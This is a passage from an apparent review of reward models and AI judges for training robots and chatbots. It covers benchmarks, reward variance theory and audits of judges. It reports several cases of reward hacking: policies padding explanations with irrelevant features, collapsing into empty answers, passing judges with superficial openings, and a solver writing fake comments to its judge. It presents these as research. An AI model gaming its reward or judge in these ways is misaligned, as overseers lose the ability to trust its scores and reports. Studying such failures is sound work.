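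In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the general model Qwen3-VL as a zero-shot judge for such videos. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements.) The judge assesses each video five times, and the video passes only if at least four verdicts are "success". To catch imagined successes, the world model then generates a second video from the same movements with different random noise. If the judge rates the second video a failure, training excludes the attempt.

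They tried several rewards on 40 simulated tasks that were new to the world model.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before practice | 43.4% |
| Classifier trained on one demonstration per task | 31.7% |
| Zero-shot Qwen3-VL | 49.4% |
| Zero-shot Qwen3-VL with the second video | 52.3% |
| Robometer | 50.6% |

The zero-shot judge did far better than the classifier, which had too few examples and made the policy worse. The judge also came close to Robometer, whose training data included these tasks. On a real robot arm, practice in imagination with the zero-shot judge raised average success on four tasks from 50.0% to 71.7%, with 30 trials per task.

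On the ten Goal tasks, which test new instructions, the more accurate reward model did not always train the better policy. Only 61.1% of the attempts that Qwen3-VL accepted were real successes, and it recognised only 24.5% of all successes. Robometer's figures were 27.5% and 8.9%. Yet without the second video, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded 61.8% of the time, against 56.8% for the one trained with Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL trained the better policy when the world model had seen a few examples of the tasks. Part of the mismatch may arise because Wang, Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on videos from the simulator, while the policies learned from videos generated by the world model.

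Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured how often rewards based on imagined videos mislead. In each of 384 simulated situations, a reward model scored imagined videos of five short movement sequences, one of which was the existing training example. The highest-scoring sequence replaced the existing example in 310 situations. When the simulator executed the movements, 219 of the 310 replacements were worse than the original. Picking the highest of several uncertain scores favours those that are too high by mistake.

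They then trained a second model, the auditor, to recognise such cases from pairs of imagined videos and actual executions. A replacement now had to have a clearly higher predicted score and a low risk rating from the auditor. This left 111 replacements, of which 59 were still worse than the original. Policies trained on the resulting examples succeeded in 76.25% of attempts, compared with 74.23% for examples chosen using the reward alone and 73.25% for the original examples.

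Much of the error came from the imagined videos. A reward model given only the first image and the planned movements picked the best option in 30.0% of cases. Adding the imagined video raised this to 33.1%, while adding a recording of the actual execution instead raised it to 50.5%. The auditor can catch some of these errors, but neither it nor the reward model is zero-shot. Kong and colleagues leave open how much new execution data the auditor would need for other policies or situations.

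### Why robots are easier to audit than chatbots

A developer who wants to use a reward model for a new physical task can record a few dozen attempts and compare the model's scores with their own judgments of the recordings. Most people can tell whether a drawer is open, and a simulator provides the exact position of every object. Developers can also easily create failures by ending a video before the robot reaches the drawer, and these don't need an expert to label them.

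Some aspects of success are harder to see. In one of Kong and colleagues' real-robot examples, two attempts pushed a block over the line, but one also hit an obstacle. The automatic checks in simulators can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits the checks in benchmarks for robot arms.

The methods for generating failures work less well with text. Cutting an answer short may improve it, as the long medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment suggest. Pairing an answer with a different question produces an obvious failure, whereas the dangerous failures are fluent answers with a false claim that only a specialist would notice. The correlation of 0.83 should not be assumed for language models either, because the link between a reward model's accuracy and the trained policy's quality is weaker for them. A chatbot can also write to its judge, as Kenton and colleagues'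 solver did with its fake comments, while a robot can influence the verdict only through what the camera records.

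## Reward model benchmarks and what they predict

A public benchmark score is a fairly good predictor of how a reward model will choose among finished answers, but a weaker predictor of how a policy trained with it will perform. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a link between accuracy and training results for robots, and chatbot developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark score rely on the same link. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the relationship between accuracy and the trained policy's performance as poorly understood.

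### How a benchmark scores a reward model

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with a good answer $y^+$ and one or more worse answers $y^-_j$. The reward model scores them all, and its accuracy is the share of the $M$ prompts on which the good answer gets the highest score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_i^+) > \max_j r(x_i, y_{ij}^-)\,\big]$$

Testing reward models on a benchmark takes much less compute than training a policy with each one. RewardBench, the first widely used reward model benchmark, pairs one good answer with one bad answer for each prompt, so guessing scores 50%. It no longer distinguishes well between good reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares eleven models, nine of which scored between 89.4% and 93.6%.

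*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving most prompts three bad answers alongside the good one, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. In Ties, one of the six subjects, each question has several right answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct colour to another.

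| Reward model | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

Skywork is a small model trained to output rewards, while the other two are general models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges. Skywork has the best average score, but Gemini is far better at mathematics, so the best choice depends on the task. These are 2025 models, and their scores are weak evidence of how well the newest general models would do.

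A fixed benchmark leaves out the answers that the policy will write once it trains against the reward model. The answers in RewardBench 2 come from 20 other models and a few people. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, which change in response to its scores. The benchmark can therefore miss a trigger for undeserved high scores that the policy later learns to exploit.

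### A test with human voters

The most direct way to check a benchmark is to train policies with several reward models and see which policies turn out best. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Part of PPE is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The rest is 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 attempts at each.

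"How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF" tested nine reward models by using each to tune a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and its highest-scoring answers were paired with lower-scoring ones for DPO. Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine tuned models and three untuned ones, casting 12,190 votes. The original Llama had a rating of 1178. Five of the tuned models reached 1189 to 1216, while the other four got 1172 to 1176, no better than before tuning. Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest reward model, produced the lowest-rated tuned model.

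Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried. They also used each reward model to rank 20 chatbots from best to worst and compared its ranking with the voters'. The agreement between the two rankings (Spearman and Kendall correlations) had almost no relationship to how good the tuned policies were. One likely reason is that a reward model can be wrong about many individual pairs and still rank whole chatbots correctly, because the mistakes average out. Those mistakes matter in DPO because it trains on the individual pairs.

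A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as mathematics or hard prompts, predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the ratings, but with only nine reward models, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared 12 measures across 12 domains, and the best of so many correlations would tend to be weaker with new reward models. Using DPO also made the results easier to predict, because the reward models scored only the original Llama's answers, so training never reinforced new answers that they scored too highly.

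### Choosing among finished answers

A reward model can also improve a chatbot's answers without training the chatbot. In *best-of-N* sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one to show the user. This is closer to what a benchmark measures than training is, because the reward model ranks answers that nobody has optimised against it.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers 49 kinds of request and has two tests. In the first, the reward model picks the better of two answers. In the second, it has to score the winning answer above every other answer in a list, so one mistake fails the whole list. If a reward model is right about 80% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, it will pass 64% of lists with two losing answers and 51% of lists with three. For helpfulness, GPT-4o scored 81.5% on pairs and 63.9% on lists.

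Zhou and colleagues then had reward models pick the best of five answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The models' RMB rankings correlated positively with the quality of the answers they chose. The list test generally predicted that quality better than the pair test, and RewardBench predicted it poorly. Among the top ten reward models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness (correlation −0.57), so an average of the two can be misleading.

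RMB's labels came from GPT-4 Turbo, which agreed with human annotators on 75% to 78% of a small sample. GPT-4o may therefore rank first overall partly because it prefers the same answers as its predecessor.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test in which 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The answers came from a fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The mathematics scores predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

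### Training and shared lineage

The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version tuned with DPO averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but above a moderate benchmark score, a higher score made little difference. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all trained policies to about the level of the DPO version, provided that the reward models suited the policy.

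Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to *lineage*, meaning the model from which a developer built the reward model. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained the Tulu 3 policy much less well than those built from Tulu 3, even though the two models share a base model and differ only in their later training. This gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the KL penalty. Reward models trained on different kinds of prompts from those in the PPO run also did worse, but by less.

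RewardBench 2 advises developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model. The advice is based on PPO runs with a single starting policy and with reward models that shared its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It also has no obvious equivalent for a zero-shot judge, which usually comes from a different developer than the policy. The runs did not include prompted judges, so whether sharing a base model with the policy matters for them remains open.

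Other training runs also suggest that benchmark scores don't fully capture how easily a policy can exploit a reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores are better overall, but that exploitability matters more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length was much more stable, and the policy's accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher.

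### Newer benchmarks

Recent benchmarks extend the same design to new kinds of output and preference. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers answers that mix text and images. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow the preferences of individual users, and compares its rankings of reward models with the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO training. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. These are higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 found for two earlier personalised tests, but still too low to choose a reward model with confidence.

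The paper also reports agreement of more than 0.9 on NDCG, a measure that gives the top of a ranking the most weight. This is much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the earlier tests scored 0.66 to 0.70 on NDCG with almost no rank correlation.

Some newer scores on RewardBench 2 are not comparable with the original ones. *R-Align* (2026) reports a score of 87.9 for the general model Qwen3-14B, but it describes its tests as pairwise, so guessing would score 50%. The result therefore does not show that Qwen is better than Skywork, which scored 84.1 on the harder original format. Qwen also scored 74.1 on HelpSteer3 and 65.2 on PPE's human votes, so its apparent quality depends heavily on the benchmark. *R-Align* also found that two judges with similar benchmark scores trained very different policies.

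On a group of benchmarks that includes RewardBench 2, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reward models that write out a judgment improved greatly from 7 to 32 billion parameters. But models that output only a number gained little from size, even at 70 billion.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy also learns from the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these distances by the *reward variance*. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

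$$V(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy writes independently. The variance is low if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. The order of those scores can still be perfect.

Their main theorem concerns a policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward in very small, exact steps. Let $\bar V$ be the average variance over the training prompts at the start. The time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least

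$$t \ge c\,\bar V^{-1/3}$$

where $c$ depends on the amount, the penalty, the answer length and the network. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy reward.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, shrinks with the variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly and the policy is slow to leave the flat region.

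For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model trains the policy faster because it gives one very good answer a much higher score than all the others. Accuracy alone therefore cannot predict training speed, though this extreme case does not show that inaccurate reward models are generally better.

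### Three answers and two reward models

In a made-up example, a policy is equally likely to write answers A, B and C. The flat model orders them correctly but gives them similar scores. The steep model wrongly puts C above B, so it gets only two of the three pairs right.

| Answer | True reward | Flat model | Steep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

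A plain policy-gradient update with step size 1 changes each answer's logit (its unnormalized log-probability) by the answer's current probability times its reward minus the average reward. For answer A, the change is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.52-0.50)=0.007$ with the flat model and $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.90-0.40)=0.167$ with the steep one. One update raises A's probability from 33.3% to 33.6% with the flat model and to 39.1% with the steep one.

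GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the advantages about equally large for both models. If the group contains each answer once and the step size stays the same, the results are:

| | Flat model | Steep model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.00027 | 0.127 |
| Gain in true reward, plain update | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| GRPO advantages of A, B and C | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1.40, −0.84, −0.56 |
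| Gain in true reward, GRPO | 0.132 | 0.121 |

With the plain update, the policy learns about 18 times as fast from the steep model as from the flat one. With GRPO, the flat model is slightly better, because its scores are in the right order and the small differences between them no longer slow learning. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes GRPO's division by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. Group normalisation therefore makes the theorem matter less in practice, at least when the scores contain no noise.

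Real scores contain noise, and normalisation enlarges that too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the average squared error of GRPO's estimated update has a lower bound proportional to $1/V$. If each score in the example had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the flat model would score C, the worst answer, above A, the best, in about 29% of cases. GRPO would then train on the wrong order at full strength. The steep model would almost never make this mistake.

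Rounding causes a different problem. If the flat model could only give scores in tenths, all three answers would get 0.5, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 and gives most of them an 8 has the same problem, even if it could correctly identify the best answer. GRPO depends on the differences between scores being large compared with the noise and the rounding.

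### What happened in real training

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward so that they could measure accuracy exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made an accurate reward model whose scores varied little, by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the reward models used a common scale, so low variance did not just reflect smaller units.

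| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flat model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. Early in training, one imperfect model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect model and sometimes fell because of reward hacking, so accuracy matters more the longer training lasts.

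After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation for accuracy is negative partly because the study compared only a few reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Razin and colleagues say the relationship can differ with other reward models.

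These runs used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts an average reward but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also apply to GRPO, but their GRPO runs tested whether different policies need different reward models and did not repeat the comparison with the flat model.

In that second set of experiments, they trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward the most, but the true reward did not rise to match. The theory could also explain Malik and colleagues' lineage effect, since a reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly and another's hardly at all, but nobody has yet shown that this is the cause.

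Reward variance does not matter for best-of-N, which simply selects the highest-scoring response. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This fits the finding that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N performance well but PPO performance poorly.

How well a benchmark predicts training results also depends on its prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared accuracy on RewardBench 2 with accuracy on prompts from the training set. RewardBench 2 accuracy was a much worse predictor of which reward model would train the better policy, and it correlated negatively with how well the trained policies performed. A small test on a developer's own prompts may therefore be more useful than a large public one.

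### When labelled scores look valid

ArmoRM gives each answer 19 scores, with labels such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "verbosity", and combines them into one reward. Each score comes from a part of the network called a *head*. The heads seem to help explain why an answer received its reward, but only if each one measures the quality it is labeled with.

An informal audit compared 19 heads with human judgments on three datasets. A head passed if it scored the preferred answer higher in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was statistically reliable. On RewardBench, whose pairs usually isolate one skill, 17 heads passed. On HelpSteer2, in which people rated several qualities of each answer separately, 18 passed. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's collection of ordinary chats, only the readability head passed. The safety head scored the preferred answer higher in 85.1% of the RewardBench pairs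 and 52.0% of the chat pairs.

According to the audit, the heads did poorly on the chats because two answers may differ in several ways at once, such as safety, clarity and detail. Tests on pairs that differed mainly in one quality support this. The verbosity head's accuracy rose from 39% on the chats to 95% on pairs chosen to differ in verbosity. But the explanation is incomplete, because 18 heads also passed on ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs, which can differ in many ways too. Another problem is that people had picked the more helpful answer in some chat pairs and the less harmful one in others, so a helpful answer could count as the wrong choice.

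A head can pass such a test even if its label is wrong. On 200 pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the safety head and 72% for the engagement head. Many of the heads' scores are correlated, so 17 passes provide much less evidence than 17 independent confirmations would. Using the safety head to explain a reward would require testing it on pairs that differ in safety but not in helpfulness.

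### How fine-tuned judges age

A benchmark score also goes out of date as the models being judged improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using three methods to train judges from three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. Each judge saw two answers by the same model to a difficult mathematics problem and had to pick the correct one. The older models that wrote answers solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

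All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Judges were generally best at assessing the kind of answer they had trained on. In the reverse test, eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did worse on the older ones, by 1.3 to 3.4 points, which suggests that the problem isn't simply that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. A policy can move away from the kind of answer its judge trained on during a single training run. The drop could then be larger than in this study, where no model had learned to exploit the judge.

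Updating an old judge can work nearly as well as training a new one. When Singh and colleagues continued training the older judges on newer answers with DPO, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on the newer answers, while the third remained 3.3 points behind.

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new answers did. Singh and colleagues tested the judges on new answers to questions from the judges' training data, and on questions the judges had never seen. Accuracy was 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the largest judge usually lost the most. Accuracy fell without a change of task, since all the questions came from the same collection of mathematics problems.

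## Audits before training on a new task

Singh and colleagues could measure how far their judges' accuracy fell on new questions because they had the correct answers. A developer has no labels for an unseen task, but can still write test answers whose order of quality is known in advance. For example, changing one number in a correct answer makes it worse, so nobody has to rate the two versions.

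### Probes with a known order

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an audit can predict, using a task for which a program can compute the true reward. An AI agent requests an action, such as sending an email, and a list of rules allows or blocks it. The rules depend on ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. The policy being trained has to explain the decision in two to four sentences. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can try them all and find which features determined each decision.

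A good explanation cites those features and no others. Let $E$ be the set of features it cites. A minimal reason $m$ is a set of features that settles the decision and would no longer do so if any were removed, and $C$ contains every feature that belongs to some minimal reason. The true reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{|E \cap C|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

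minus small penalties for great length or for naming the wrong decision. $P$ falls when the explanation cites irrelevant features, and $R$ falls when it leaves out relevant ones.

Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this exact judge in seven ways. The *outcome-only* judge checks whether the explanation names the right decision and ignores the reasons. The *sufficiency* judge measures how far the cited features settle the decision, and the *recall-only* judge uses $R$ without $P$, so neither penalizes irrelevant extra features. *Extraction noise* randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited. The *coarse* judge treats related features as the same, and the *stale* judge uses a rule list with one rule missing. The seventh, an AI judge, uses Claude Haiku instead of a program to identify the cited features.

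The audit needs no policy because templates generate the explanations. For each of 60 situations, they produce six kinds: faithful, partial, padded with every feature, bare (the decision without reasons), wrong about the decision, and citing only irrelevant features. The audit measures the selection error over pairs of these explanations, counting a tied score as half an error. It also records the *signed gap*, which is the judge's average score minus the average true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues call a judge optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

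In a made-up case, four features settle a decision and an auditor writes four explanations, all naming the right decision.

| Explanation | True reward | Recall-only | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the four features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cites two of the four | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cites all ten features | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cites only irrelevant features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

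These make six pairs. The recall-only judge wrongly scores the padded explanation above the partial one and ties it with the faithful one, so its selection error is 1.5/6, or 0.25. Its scores are 0.07 too high on average. The outcome-only judge gives every explanation the same score, so its selection error is 0.5, no better than guessing. If the auditor had left out the padded explanation, the recall-only judge would have made no errors.

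### Four training outcomes

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each judge while the exact judge scored the same explanations. Before training, the policy's true reward was 0.731 on held-out rule lists. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Judge | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with no signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
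| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| AI judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

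The policy hacked the sufficiency and recall-only judges by padding its explanations with extra features. In one run, the average number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6, and the judge's scores approached the maximum while the true reward fell. Explanation length did not reveal the padding, because the explanations got shorter.

The outcome-only judge gave the policy little useful feedback. Almost every explanation named the right decision and got full marks, so most groups had identical scores and no effect on training. With ten features, a 15% chance of flipping each one alters about 80% of explanations. This noise weakened the training signal, and the policy ended up worse than it began. The stale, coarse and AI judges did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly, even when their scores were wrong. The two runs with the exact judge differ by 0.067, so smaller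 differences in the table mean little.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results in a formula for the damage, meaning the average final reward under the exact judge minus the final reward under the degraded one:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error, $u$ is the share of training steps that carry any signal, and $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic judges and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. A short pilot run can estimate $u$. The formula gives damage of 0.207 for the first sufficiency run, where the actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only judge it gives 0.071, less than half the actual 0.158. The formula was fitted after these 13 runs had finished, so its good fit to them is not a prediction.

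In a second, fairer round of experiments, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions beforehand, rewrote the training program, and varied the model, its initial training and the numerical precision. The sufficiency judge did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was clear in seven. Optimistic judges again did more damage for a given selection error. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the first round, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. One prediction that held was that a better initial policy would be more likely to hack the judge. With a stronger start, the damage to a Phi model rose from 0.017 to 0.087. The audit can therefore flag a dangerous judge, but it can't predict how much a particular policy will lose.

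The AI judge is the most relevant case for AI feedback, and it did no measurable harm because its lists of cited features closely matched the program's. But it had a much narrower job than most AI judges. It only had to list the features an explanation mentioned, and the exact formula handled the rest of the scoring, including the penalty for padding. A judge that rates the whole explanation out of ten might well miss padding. The result also comes from only one run.

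That run also shows a weakness in the signed gap. The AI judge looked strict on the probes, but on the untrained policy's own explanations its average score was 0.884, compared with a true reward of 0.731. The sign depends on which texts the auditor includes, so the low selection error is the better explanation for the harmless result.

Arunkumar and colleagues present their audit as an answer to Egashira and colleagues' finding that average error rates do not predict what training will do, but it is only a partial answer. The probes include behaviour that the policy rarely shows at first, such as citing everything, so they can reveal an exploitable error before the policy learns to exploit it. However, they can test only behaviour that someone thought to include. A set of probes for Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task would have exposed the "python" trigger only if it had contained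 a fake program.

### Changes that should not matter

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model becomes less confident in the better answer when something irrelevant changes. It starts with prompts that each have two answers, one known to be better, and alters them in ten ways. Five alter the prompt by adding quotation marks for emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typing errors. The other five alter the answers by substituting synonyms, making them longer, adding Markdown formatting, translating them, or both translating and formatting them.

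For each pair $i$, the reward model's confidence $M_i$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins. If its lead shrinks from 2 points to 1, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73, but the order is still right, so an accuracy test would notice nothing. The audit records the drop $\Delta_i = M_i - M'_i$, where $M'_i$ is the confidence after the change, and calculates an effect size:

$$\hat e = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta)}$$

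The next step is to check whether the average drop could be due to chance. If the change made no difference, a drop of 0.10 would be as likely as a rise of 0.10. The test therefore flips the signs of the drops at random many times and counts how often the new average is at least as extreme as the real one. If this happens $c$ times in $B$ attempts, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

Six pairs might have drops of 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and −0.02, which give a mean of 0.08 and an effect size of 1.34. Only two of the 64 possible patterns of signs give a mean of 0.08 or more, so the probability of a mean that large by chance is 2/64, or about 3%. Real effects are smaller, and an auditor needs about 155 pairs to detect an effect size of 0.2 four times out of five at the 5% level. Ten independent tests at that level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so Zang and colleagues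 adjust the thresholds to limit the share of false alarms among the weaknesses they report.

In an audit of 26 reward models on chat prompts, 21 were reported as failing, although the detailed results show at least one significant drop for 22. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and substituting synonyms did so for 20. Changes to the answers generally did more harm than changes to the prompt, and the models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

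Skywork-Reward-V2 8B had the best average in Malik and colleagues' benchmark table, yet it had significant drops in six of the ten scenarios. Even a meaningless web link after the prompt lowered its confidence (effect size 0.255).

Zang and colleagues also checked whether the audit predicts anything about training. They used five low-risk and five high-risk reward models to train two policies each, one on clean data and one on data with similar disturbances. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on disturbed data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Picking models from the two ends of the scale tends to strengthen such a correlation. The comparison also doesn't show which reward model trains the best policy, because it only measures how much disturbed data harms each model's policy.

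The method needs pairs with a known winner, which an unseen task lacks, but probes can supply them. A developer also has to check that each change is irrelevant. A synonym can alter the meaning of a legal or medical answer, in which case a drop in the reward model's confidence may be correct.

### The same answer in another form

A simpler test is to rewrite one correct answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, so that any rejection must be a false negative. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied this test to four configurations of rule-based mathematics checkers, using 4,990 answers and 43 kinds of change, for 307,420 verdicts in total. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to support, so these rates come from somewhat different sets of answers. Even so, two configurations of the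 same software library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs.

Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. In one configuration, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of them, and a full stop after a correct answer could be enough to get it rejected. Another checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers and accepted all the others. If the training program gives the cases without a verdict a reward of zero, they have the same effect on the policy as false negatives, but the remedy is to fix a crash rather than change the standard.

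Xin also made small changes that do alter the meaning. One checker allowed errors of up to 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the correct number was 10,000 or more. The average error rate of 16.0% doesn't show this threshold, and a test using only numbers below 10,000 would have missed the fault.

The same method works for AI judges. An auditor can give a judge the same answer with different spacing, units or order of points. This doesn't measure how often the policy will use each form, and Xin trained no policies. A judge can also pass by giving every version of a wrong answer the same verdict.

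### Empty and superficial answers

Other judges besides Llama-3-70B also accept a stock opening in place of an answer. This is easy to test for, because a blank text or an introduction alone deserves no credit on any task. The studies that Gupta and Joshi review found very different error rates. On average, superficial inputs passed 66.8% of the time with Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with OpenAI's o1. Larger judges were not reliably safer. In another study, simple patterns fooled judges up to 77.9% of the time when the judges wrote out their verdict, while judges that only output a classification resisted them well.

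These faults matter because a policy can find them on its own during training. In one set of ten training runs on mathematics, five collapsed, mostly into empty answers. So it is worth scoring a few hundred blank or superficial texts before any run. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a search aimed at one judge can find inputs that a standard list lacks. Even after researchers retrained judges to resist such inputs, a new search found others that the judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

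An audit should include wrong answers that are hard to recognise. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A policy's mistakes may likewise become harder to catch as it improves during training, so it helps to include mistakes from a model better than the policy.

### Searching for features the judge favours

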